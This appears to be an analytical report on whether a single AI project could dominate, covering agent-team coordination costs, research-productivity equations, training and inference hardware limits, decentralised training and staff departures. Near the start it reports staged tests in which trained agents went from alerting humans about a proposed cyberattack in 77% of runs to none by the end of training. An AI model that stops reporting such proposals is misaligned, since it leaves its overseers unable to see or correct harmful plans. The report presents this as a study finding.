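Results also varied widely by task. On a benchmark of professional work, the score rose from 21.4% with one agent to 30.3% with a team of up to two specialists and 37.0% with up to eight. On a difficult programming benchmark, it rose from 27.5% to 35.3% with two and then fell to 23.5% with eight. Across long training tasks, the amount of code grew in proportion to the number of specialists raised to the power 0.41, so a team with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as a team with one. The exponent was higher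 for open-ended tasks (0.66) than for those with a fixed specification (0.31). Lines of code are a crude measure, and including the chief executive's contribution makes growth look slower than it was. But the difference in exponents suggests that tasks with a fixed specification run out of useful work for extra agents, as may have happened with pandoc.

Easier coordination could also leave an owner less informed. In staged tests, the trained agents almost always refused to do anything harmful, but in two of three scenarios they became much less likely to report a problem to people outside the team. When other agents proposed a cyberattack, at least one agent alerted the humans in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test that explanation.

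### From a thousand agents to a million

These experiments suggest that Dai's argument that copies with one aim would avoid most coordination costs is somewhat too optimistic. Cursor's agents wasted most of their time queueing, and Avalon-M1's largest teams spent 30% of theirs on coordination even though every agent had the same weights and reward. But these costs depended heavily on how people organised the agents. Cursor went from twenty agents that achieved little to hundreds that could work together, mainly by changing how it organised them, so a limit that researchers find with one design may be poor evidence of the limits of another.

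Extrapolating the measured costs to a million copies is close to guesswork, because the two available formulas give very different results and neither comes from teams of more than nine agents. Kim and colleagues' formula implies that each copy would need about 60,000 turns, a severe diseconomy of scale. The reporting-tree formula, with *c* at 12%, implies that coordination would never take more than 24% of a copy's time on average, so a million copies would be barely worse off than nine. Even if the tree formula is right, it covers only the average time spent coordinating. The copy at the top could still be overloaded, and messages would still take time to pass through the layers.

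Larger teams exist, but they had help from humans or formed layers. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Human researchers chose the version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents around and passed ideas between groups. Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on day-long tasks and found diminishing returns. On one kind of task, a team of 100 with only messaging tools organised itself into two tiers, with a dozen sub-leaders. If the sub-leaders divided the remaining agents equally, each led about seven, similar to the number a human manager leads.

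Most of these experiments also measure diminishing returns, whereas the case against a dominant AI project depends on diseconomies of scale. Putting 1,024 agents on pandoc is like adding bakers to a bakery with one oven. A company with a million copies would not put them all on a program of 104,000 lines. It might have a thousand teams of a thousand working on different products, and the important question would be how much work it took to make the teams consistent with one another.

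A better test would compare one organisation of 1,000 agents with ten separate organisations of 100, with the same total computation and the same large collection of work for each side. If the single organisation did worse, that would directly support the transfer premise, at least at that size. If it did better, the benefits of coordination would outweigh its overhead. None of the experiments here made this comparison.

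The experiments also tested conditions that were unusually favorable to teams. The agents in Agensh could run the original program at any time to find the right answer, which no company designing a new product can do. Most runs lasted hours or days, too short for copies in different jobs to develop different habits or conflicting goals. Nearly all the largest teams wrote software or proved theorems, where computers can easily check much of the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale, even though the company can run more of them than almost anyone.

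The best-supported conclusion is that developers can use large teams to finish work sooner by using more computation, but each hour saved takes more computation as the team grows. A project with far more chips than its rivals could accept this inefficiency and finish first, even if its cost per unit of output were much higher than theirs. Diseconomies of scale would then make its lead expensive but would not prevent it as long as the project could pay.

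## Estimating the return to adding researchers inside one project

Research can have diminishing returns even when researchers don't need to coordinate. Suppose 100 laboratories are looking for a better battery without communicating. Several will test the same material, and some of the best experiments can't start until earlier ones are finished, so the hundredth laboratory probably adds less than the first. An AI project that put millions of copies of its AI to work on improving AI could have the same problem, even if the copies coordinated perfectly.

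Discoveries may also get harder to make over time, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. This would eventually slow down even a researcher working alone.

### The research equation

Economists usually combine the two effects in an equation from the growth economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. In AI research, *A* usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, so it doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves its growth rate unless the project adds researchers.

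The other exponent, λ, measures how much a project gains from having more researchers working at the same time. (It is unrelated to the λ in Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's model.) If λ is below 1, research has a parallelisation penalty, meaning that doubling the researchers less than doubles progress. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much progress.

| λ | Progress with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 10,000 times |
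|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 16 |

The case in the last column is possible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. If AI systems as good as expert researchers needed no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Whether the new workforce would speed up research 10,000-fold or 16-fold depends on λ.

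A low λ reduces the advantage of being bigger. At λ = 0.3, a project with ten times as many researchers as its rival advances only twice as fast from the same starting point. This is not a diseconomy of scale, because ten rival companies with 100 researchers each would keep their results secret and probably repeat more work than one company with 1,000.

### What the historical data can show

If technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, the two effects in the equation must cancel out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of researchers. In an interview for Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell cites a finding that research inputs over the past century had to grow three times as fast as productivity, which puts the ratio at about a third for the whole economy. The ratio seems to be higher for AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,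 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

λ can't be inferred from steady growth, though, because setting both exponents to 0.5 fits just as well as setting both to 1. Either way, ten times the researchers would eventually produce ten times the level of technology. But the initial speed-up would be about threefold with exponents of 0.5 and tenfold with exponents of 1, which matters a lot in a race.

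Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated both exponents for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress, which is the opposite of a parallelisation penalty and hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill used the number of paper authors to measure the number of researchers, and computing power was growing quickly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. The estimates are also very uncertain. In one subfield, the 90% interval for λ/β runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

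Chan and colleagues use these averages to estimate what might happen if AI took over all AI research. The effective number of researchers would then grow in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* would be proportional to *A*^(λ−β), or *A*^0.39. Each doubling of *A* would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

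If λ is 0.5 and β falls in proportion, keeping λ/β the same, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes between three and a half and four years. A parallelisation penalty would therefore delay the acceleration without preventing it, provided λ/β stayed above 1 and there were no other obstacles.

Trammell's more basic objection is that the equation sets no limit on how much parallel work can speed up a project. Even at λ = 0.5, it implies that enough researchers could finish any project in an arbitrarily short time. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up an assembly line, where more engineers will make faster progress but there is a limit to what any number of them can do in five minutes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including a 20-day training run that can't be shortened. Adding researchers can never make the project more than five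 times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that training the largest models can take three months or more, and that economists have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year.

Trammell thinks the equation could also be too pessimistic. He attributes the parallelisation penalty largely to slow communication between human brains, and an AI project could build larger minds instead of adding more small ones. If he is right, a λ estimated from human research already includes some coordination costs, so a forecaster who applies it and then subtracts a separate coordination cost would count some losses twice.

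### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a project multiplies its researchers but not its chips, they may have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing power. The table shows how much research effort would grow if the chips stayed fixed and the two inputs started out equally important. A parallelisation penalty would reduce these figures further.

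| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. This suggests computing power can replace staff fairly easily, and gives an estimated σ of 2.58.

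Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew quickly. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers needed them. With this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

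Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 annual observations. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third as large as training computing at every company and in every year. In the second version, as they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

Much of the dispute is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and that AI might get better at this. But some improvements help much more at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A low σ would slow every project, but it would favour the one with the most chips, because its rivals could not make up for having fewer chips by running more or cleverer copies.

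### Duplicated ideas

Copies of one model may also keep producing the same ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing bias in language models. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed the model not to repeat them. A program then counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity in meaning to an earlier one was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 ideas per topic were not duplicates, which is the 5% figure that Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) cite in *A Society of Researchers*. Each new batch contained a smaller proportion of original ideas.

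If each idea had come from a different researcher, and only distinct ideas counted as progress, 4,000 researchers would have made 200 times as much progress as one. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.64. But the number of distinct ideas had almost stopped growing by the 4,000th idea, so another 4,000 researchers would have added very little.

This is weak evidence about a project in late 2026, because the model is two years old and the topics were narrow. Nobody collected 4,000 human ideas on one topic for comparison. Expert reviewers also rated the AI's top-ranked ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Copies that had spent months on different experiments would probably have more varied ideas than a model answering nearly the same prompt thousands of times.

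Asaria and colleagues propose to keep AI researchers diverse by borrowing institutions from human science. A person announces a research topic and a budget, and AI agents that lead research groups decide whether to apply. Three AI judges independently score each proposal for its method, value and boldness, and the best proposals win computing time. Some lead agents are "mavericks" who propose risky work, while "followers" extend promising results and "skeptics" try to refute them. The agents present their findings at occasional conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead.

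Asaria and colleagues have tried this with about ten thousand agents, a few hundred of them leading groups. One group reported that it could train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing power by enlarging a smaller trained model, but not all the other groups that tested the claim agreed. Nobody outside has reviewed the results. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner, or with an unorganised crowd of agents, using the same computing power. The institutions also have coordination costs, since one small call for proposals attracted nearly 100 for the judges to read.

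### One training run for every copy

AI also has a source of increasing returns that human workers lack, because one training run serves every copy. Epoch AI represents this with a simple formula, in which *T* is the computing power used to train the model and *I* is the computing power used to run it:

output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*.

Doubling *I* doubles output because twice as many copies are working. The exponent *c* measures how much extra training raises the output of each unit of computation used to run the copies. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

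Suppose two rival projects each have one unit of *T* and one of *I*, so each produces one unit of output. If they merge and train a single model, they have two units of each, and at *c* = 1 they produce 2 × 2 = 4 units, which doubles their combined output without any new chips. At *c* = 0.5 they would produce 2.8 units, or 41% more than they produced separately. The costs of running a larger organisation would have to outweigh this economy of scale for the merger to reduce output.

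The formula assumes that the output of the copies simply adds up. That is reasonable for translating documents but less so for research. With a parallelisation penalty, research progress would instead be proportional to (*I* × *T*^*c*)^λ. At *c* = 1, doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies progress by 2^(2λ). Progress therefore exactly doubles at λ = 0.5, and rises by only 52% at λ = 0.3. (This leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.)

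Epoch AI notes that extra training can usually replace computation used to run a model only over a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some point further training stops improving performance on a given task. Physical limits on the size of a training run could end the increasing returns sooner.

### How far AI speeds up research in late 2026

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. This share doesn't measure the speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

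Staff estimates are higher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a self-assessed speed-up of about fourfold, while METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they use it to test whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. Their calculation goes roughly as follows:

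1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
2. If λ/β is 1, research effort must grow by 15% for each of these gains, or progress will slow down.
3. AI progress therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.
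4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

On this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, and a twofold gain, about 4% per point, would fall much further short. But the threshold depends on λ/β. It falls to 11% if λ/β is 1.4, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and to 8% if λ/β is 1.9, their highest central estimate. The fourfold gain would just pass the 8% threshold. This comparison is loose because the two papers measure research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to be worth more than it was a year ago. If so, an average over 16 points understates the effect of the newest models.

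Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to work that computers can check quickly, such as making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all economically useful skills. A project could then pull ahead in AI research and mathematics and still be far from producing most of world output.

An acceleration would also make a lead of a given length more valuable. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 4.5 months and one project is 4.5 months ahead of its rival, so its algorithms are twice as efficient. If both projects advanced ten times as fast and the rival remained 4.5 months behind, the leader's algorithms would be ten doublings ahead, or about 1,000 times as efficient.

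## Checking the physical limits on one training or inference system

A project can spread the cost of one training run over every copy of a model, so it gains from making that run as large as possible. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results at every step. Beyond some size, these exchanges take up so much of the time that the project can no longer improve its model much just by buying more chips.

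### How developers divide a training run

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and the software calculates how to change every parameter so that the model would predict that text slightly better. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so the steps must run in order. Within a step, developers can divide the work in four ways, and the largest runs combine them.

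| What the developer divides | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The batch, with a copy of the whole model for each share of the text | proposed changes to every parameter | once per step |
| The stack of layers, with text passing from group to group as on an assembly line | intermediate results for each token | at each boundary between groups |
| A single layer | partial sums that the chips have to add together | in every layer |
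| The "expert" networks of a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token | intermediate results for tokens sent to each expert | in most layers |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how much data each method moves. If a developer divides the batch among copies of the model, each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, one while the copies add up their proposed changes and one when they share the total. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 200 billion numbers per copy at every step.

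Dividing a single layer among chips requires so many exchanges that developers usually do it only among chips with very fast connections. Dividing the stack of layers takes far less communication, but chips may stand idle. If eight groups of chips pass a whole batch along the line, only one group works at a time. If the developer cuts the batch into 32 pieces, the groups can work on different pieces at once, and each is idle 18% of the time (7/(7 + 32)). Newer schedules can remove almost all of this waiting.

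Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible gain when part of a job has to happen in sequence. If that part takes a fraction *s* of the time on one chip, then *n* chips speed up the job by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If 1% of a job can't be split across chips (*s* = 1%), 100 chips run it about 50 times as fast as one chip, and 10,000 chips run it about 99 times as fast. No number of chips can run it more than 100 times as fast.

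Developers have mostly avoided this limit by giving the chips more to do. A bigger model has wider layers and needs more training text, so its developer can divide each step among more chips. How long this can continue depends on how quickly batches and layers can grow.

### The critical batch size

Each training step changes the model according to a sample of text, called a batch. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which changes would help, but once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. The batch size at which extra text starts to help much less is called the critical batch size. In a widely used approximation, a step with batch size *b* makes 1/(1 + *c*/*b*) times as much progress as a step with an unlimited batch, where *c* is the critical batch size. The table shows what this implies for a whole training run.

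| Batch, compared with the critical size | Steps, compared with the fewest possible | Tokens, compared with the fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| one-tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| equal | 2 | 2 |
| ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of training steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much computation. A developer in a hurry might accept the extra computation once, but could not gain much from another tenfold increase. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that training with the largest batch the hardware can handle may therefore be a mistake.

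The critical batch size rises as developers train on more text. *Power Lines* (2025) cites earlier research which found that it grows roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47 and barely depends on model size. It also rises during a training run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their billion-parameter model ended up slightly better than the original version after 43% fewer steps.

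### Moving data and waiting for signals

Chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch data. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. The chip stays busy only if it uses each number it reads many times, which requires large blocks of work. Dividing a run among more chips makes the blocks smaller, so each chip spends more of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips.

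Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s to find where this waiting becomes serious. For ordinary models, each chip's useful speed fell below 80% of what it could sustain alone once the run exceeded about 2 × 10^28 operations. The largest run in mid-2025 was around a fiftieth of that size. Adding chips beyond the threshold still helps for a while. In their analysis, ten times as many chips typically do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work when the data transfer rate is the bottleneck.

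Signal delay sets a harder limit, because every step has to pass through all the layers in order however many chips are available. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A multiplication and the exchange that follows it take at least about 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months contain about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
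3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
4. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations.

The limit on the size of a run grows with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch quadruples the limit. Halving the delay or the number of layers would have the same effect, as would letting the run last twice as long.

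The 2024 thresholds now look too low, mainly because batches can probably be larger. For a run of 2 × 10^28 operations, the formula that *Power Lines* cites gives a critical batch of about 136 million tokens instead of 4 million. The model might also need three times as many layers. Putting both changes into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equation raises their first threshold roughly a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10^30. The formula was fitted to a model with 302 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The comparison is loose because V3 is a sparse model.

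Nvidia also now sells racks in which 72 chips share fast links, whereas the simulated H100s had such links only within groups of eight. In the simulation, giving every chip fast links raised the threshold twentyfold.

A run of 2 × 10^29 operations, the size Berg and Ho considered possible for a national project, may therefore be feasible without much waiting. Cost would probably limit a developer before signal delay did, because a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 chip rental prices.

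### Hardware failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others, because no step can finish until every chip has finished its share of the work. *Agora* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours. Most interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. The run used about 16,000 H100s, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. That is about one interruption per chip every 5.6 years.

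If failures are independent, the expected time between them is the expected time for a single chip divided by the number of chips. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a million chips would have one every three minutes.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates much worse conditions, with one failure per chip each year. It compares a conventional system that can pause after a failure, reorganise and continue on its remaining chips, with one that divides the chips into eight units. These units train separately and exchange results in the background, so a failure interrupts only one of them.

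| Chips | Time between failures at Meta's rate | Time between failures in the simulation | Useful work, one unit | Useful work, eight units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 20 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 5 minutes | 53 seconds | 69% | 94% |
| 2.4 million | 74 seconds | 13 seconds | 40% | 80% |

Failures are therefore a diseconomy of scale, since the share of work lost rises with the size of the system. But the losses in the table are probably too high for a well-run cluster. At Meta's failure rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 425,000 did in the simulation, so a single unit might do useful work around 75% of the time.

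Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the new method's 88% with 27% for conventional training in a simulation with 1.2 million chips. This makes the new method look better because the 27% is for a system that cannot continue on its remaining chips after some fail. The fairer comparison is with a system that can, which reaches 58%.

### Power, cooling and the grid

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* had listed xAI's first Colossus site at 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 240, and reported plans to expand both beyond a gigawatt. For comparison, an aluminium smelter in Bahrain, one of the world's most power-intensive industrial plants, uses 1.6 gigawatts.

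The national project in Berg and Ho's calculation would need 7.4 gigawatts, enough to power nearly eight sites the size of Colossus 2. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's forecast that, if trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts for 2 million chips.

Supplying this much power in one place can take years because a utility may have to build new lines and substations as well as power stations. One response is to build power plants for data centres on old industrial sites, which often already have transmission lines. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) describes a gas plant under construction on the site of a former coal-fired station in Homer City, Pennsylvania. It will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand.

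Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A 946-megawatt site that removed all its heat by evaporating water would lose about 400 litres of water a second. Sealed cooling systems use much less water but generally need more electricity for fans and chillers. Cooling therefore makes some locations unsuitable and adds to the power bill, but it doesn't set an obvious maximum size for a site.

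Power is likely to limit a single site before signal delay does. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations by 2030. A network of sites across the United States might have 2 to 45 gigawatts, so a developer that could train one model at many sites could scale up training much further.

### Training one model at several sites

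Conventional training would require enormous bandwidth between sites, because the sites would have to exchange changes to every parameter at every step. The DiLoCo method, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Each site starts with the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. It trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
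3. It sends out the difference between its starting parameters and its current ones.
4. The system averages these differences, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the result back to every site.

Sites can also compress the differences, send different parts of the model at different times, and keep training while the data are in transit. The newer decoupled version updates the shared model without waiting for slow or failed sites. Douillard reports that with eight sites, this cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods could have over the same connections.

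Covenant-72B appears to be the largest run over the open internet to complete a substantial amount of training. Volunteers, paid through a blockchain, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants compressed their results 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps.

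Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. It did slightly worse on several other tests. These results are decent evidence that the method works, but they do little to show how much efficiency was lost, because the two models used different training data and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much. Training Covenant-72B also took about 5 × 10^23 operations, around a thousandth of the number used in the largest runs of 2025.

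Other developers have claimed larger models. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, says its training method has handled 107 billion parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports splitting a 100-billion-parameter model by layers among 48 chips in five data centres and training it about 65% as fast as on chips in one place. But that run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so it tested the system but did not produce a finished model.

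Large companies may have done much more without publishing the details. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, though it is not clear how many or how far apart they were. It also quotes an analyst saying Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre.

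The main drawback of infrequent exchange is that the sites' models diverge, so averaging them is less effective than training one model. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 study by Zachary Charles and colleagues that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run at one site to reach the same quality, which is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the requirement kept growing by the same factor with each doubling of sites, ten sites would need 1.57 times as much computation and so do the work of about 6.4, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

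The loss may be smaller for large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) emphasises a different result from the same study, that the method improves with model size and sometimes beats conventional training. In Google's tests, training across eight units also matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has published such a comparison near the size of today's leading models, so a forecaster should allow for a loss between almost nothing and a third for a handful of large sites. Even a loss of a third would leave eight sites with more than five times the training capacity of one.

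### Generating answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips must read all the parameters the model uses for it, so the speed of a single answer depends mainly on how fast the chips read their memory. Dividing the model among more chips speeds up the reading, but the chips must then exchange partial results in every layer.

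Suppose a model the size of Covenant-72B, with 80 layers and one byte per parameter, runs on H100 chips, each of which reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. The chips exchange results twice per layer, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, which is typical for eight H100s in one server and optimistic for a larger number of chips.

| Chips working on one answer | Time to read parameters | Time for exchanges | Tokens per second |
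|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 ms | none | 47 |
| 8 | 2.7 ms | 1.6 ms | 230 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 1.6 ms | 520 |

Adding chips can't push this model above 625 tokens a second, because the exchanges between chips alone take 1.6 milliseconds per token. Developers can raise the limit somewhat, for instance by having a small model predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check together. But splitting the model across 64 chips produces one answer only 11 times as fast as a single chip does, while running a separate copy on each chip produces 64 times as many answers in the same time. The copies don't need to exchange anything, and if one chip fails, the others carry on.

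Serving many users also makes each chip more productive. Once a chip has read a parameter, it can use that parameter for many conversations at once. An H100 could in principle handle about 300 conversations before calculation, rather than memory, became the bottleneck. The number is lower in practice because the chip also has to store and read a record of each conversation.

Even at the speed limit for one answer, a copy could work very fast by human standards. At 520 tokens a second, it could write 500,000 tokens, which Chan and colleagues equate with a day's research, in about 16 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for experiments. Finishing a long problem much faster would require dividing it among several copies, which would add the coordination costs seen in teams of AI agents.

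Training also increasingly depends on generating answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to favour the better ones. The copies of the model that make the attempts can be a few steps out of date, so they need little contact with the chips doing the training. Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect, used four times as much computing power to generate attempts as to train on them. Limits on tightly connected systems matter less for this kind of work.

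### One project with many systems

At the end of 2025, the largest data centres each held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. A limit on the size of one site or one training run is therefore little evidence of how much computing power a single owner could control. A project that had reached the largest useful training run could use all its further chips to run more copies of its model, and if the copies did separate jobs, its output would grow roughly in proportion.

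A ceiling on training would still help a dominant project's rivals. Suppose output is proportional to *I* × *T* (inference compute times training compute), so that extra training is as valuable as extra copies. A project with ten times its rival's chips for both purposes then produces 100 times as much. But if both projects have enough chips for the largest useful training run, their models can be equally good, and the bigger project produces only ten times as much by running ten times as many copies. To get a better model, it would need some other advantage, such as secret algorithms or data that its rival could not get.

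The bigger project could also use its spare chips to train several specialised models. It would then have to pass work between them and keep their plans consistent, as any large organisation does with its departments. The models would not share weights, so the project could rely less on the common aims and easy communication that Dai expects between copies of one model.

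## Estimating how fast departing staff erode a lead

A project that keeps its best algorithms secret still has to tell its own researchers about them, and any of those researchers may leave for a rival. How much this matters depends on the project's frontier lead, which is how far ahead of the next-best AI developer it is in time, and on how much of that time a rival can save by hiring the project's researchers.

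### What a departing researcher can take

Much of research is finding out what doesn't work. Someone who has spent a year improving a model knows which ideas failed, which looked good in small tests but failed at full size, and roughly which settings worked. The law generally lets people use their skill and experience in a new job but forbids them to take confidential documents. A former employer would find it hard to prove that someone avoided an idea because they remembered it failing.

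| Asset | Does it leave with a researcher? | What a rival saves by getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about what to try | yes | experiments |
| Memory of failed experiments | mostly | experiments |
| Recipes (exact code, settings and data mixtures) | partly, or wholly by theft | weeks or months of rebuilding |
| Training data | only by theft | collecting and cleaning it |
| Weights | only by theft | the whole training run |
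| Chips | no | |

Suppose a rival is nine months behind because it needs six months of experiments and a three-month training run. If a recruit cuts the experiments to one month, the rival will match the leader's present model in four months. Hiring can't reduce this below three months, the length of the training run. By the time the rival matches that model, the leader will have made further progress, and the recruit's knowledge will be out of date.

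A rival therefore needs a steady supply of leaks to stay close. Suppose it has fewer chips and falls three months further behind each year, but each leak closes a fifth of the gap. With *n* evenly spaced leaks a year, the gap just before each leak settles at 3/(0.2*n*) months, which is 15 months with one leak a year and under four months with four. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why how often staff leave may matter more than any single departure.

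### Evidence from semiconductors and cars

In September 1957, eight researchers left the semiconductor laboratory that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, had started in California about two years earlier. They disliked his management and wanted to make silicon transistors, while he preferred a different device. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor with about $1.4 million from an East Coast camera company, and it was selling transistors within a year. Shockley's laboratory never made a profit, and its owner sold it in 1960.

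Fairchild then lost its own employees, some of whom founded Intel in 1968 and AMD in 1969. AnnaLee Saxenian reports in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that most of the 31 semiconductor firms started in Silicon Valley in the 1960s had roots in Fairchild. But Fairchild declined slowly. Its share of American semiconductor sales was still rising in the mid-1960s, years after it invented its most important manufacturing process in 1959. It had also licensed that process to competitors, so departures were not the only way its knowledge spread.

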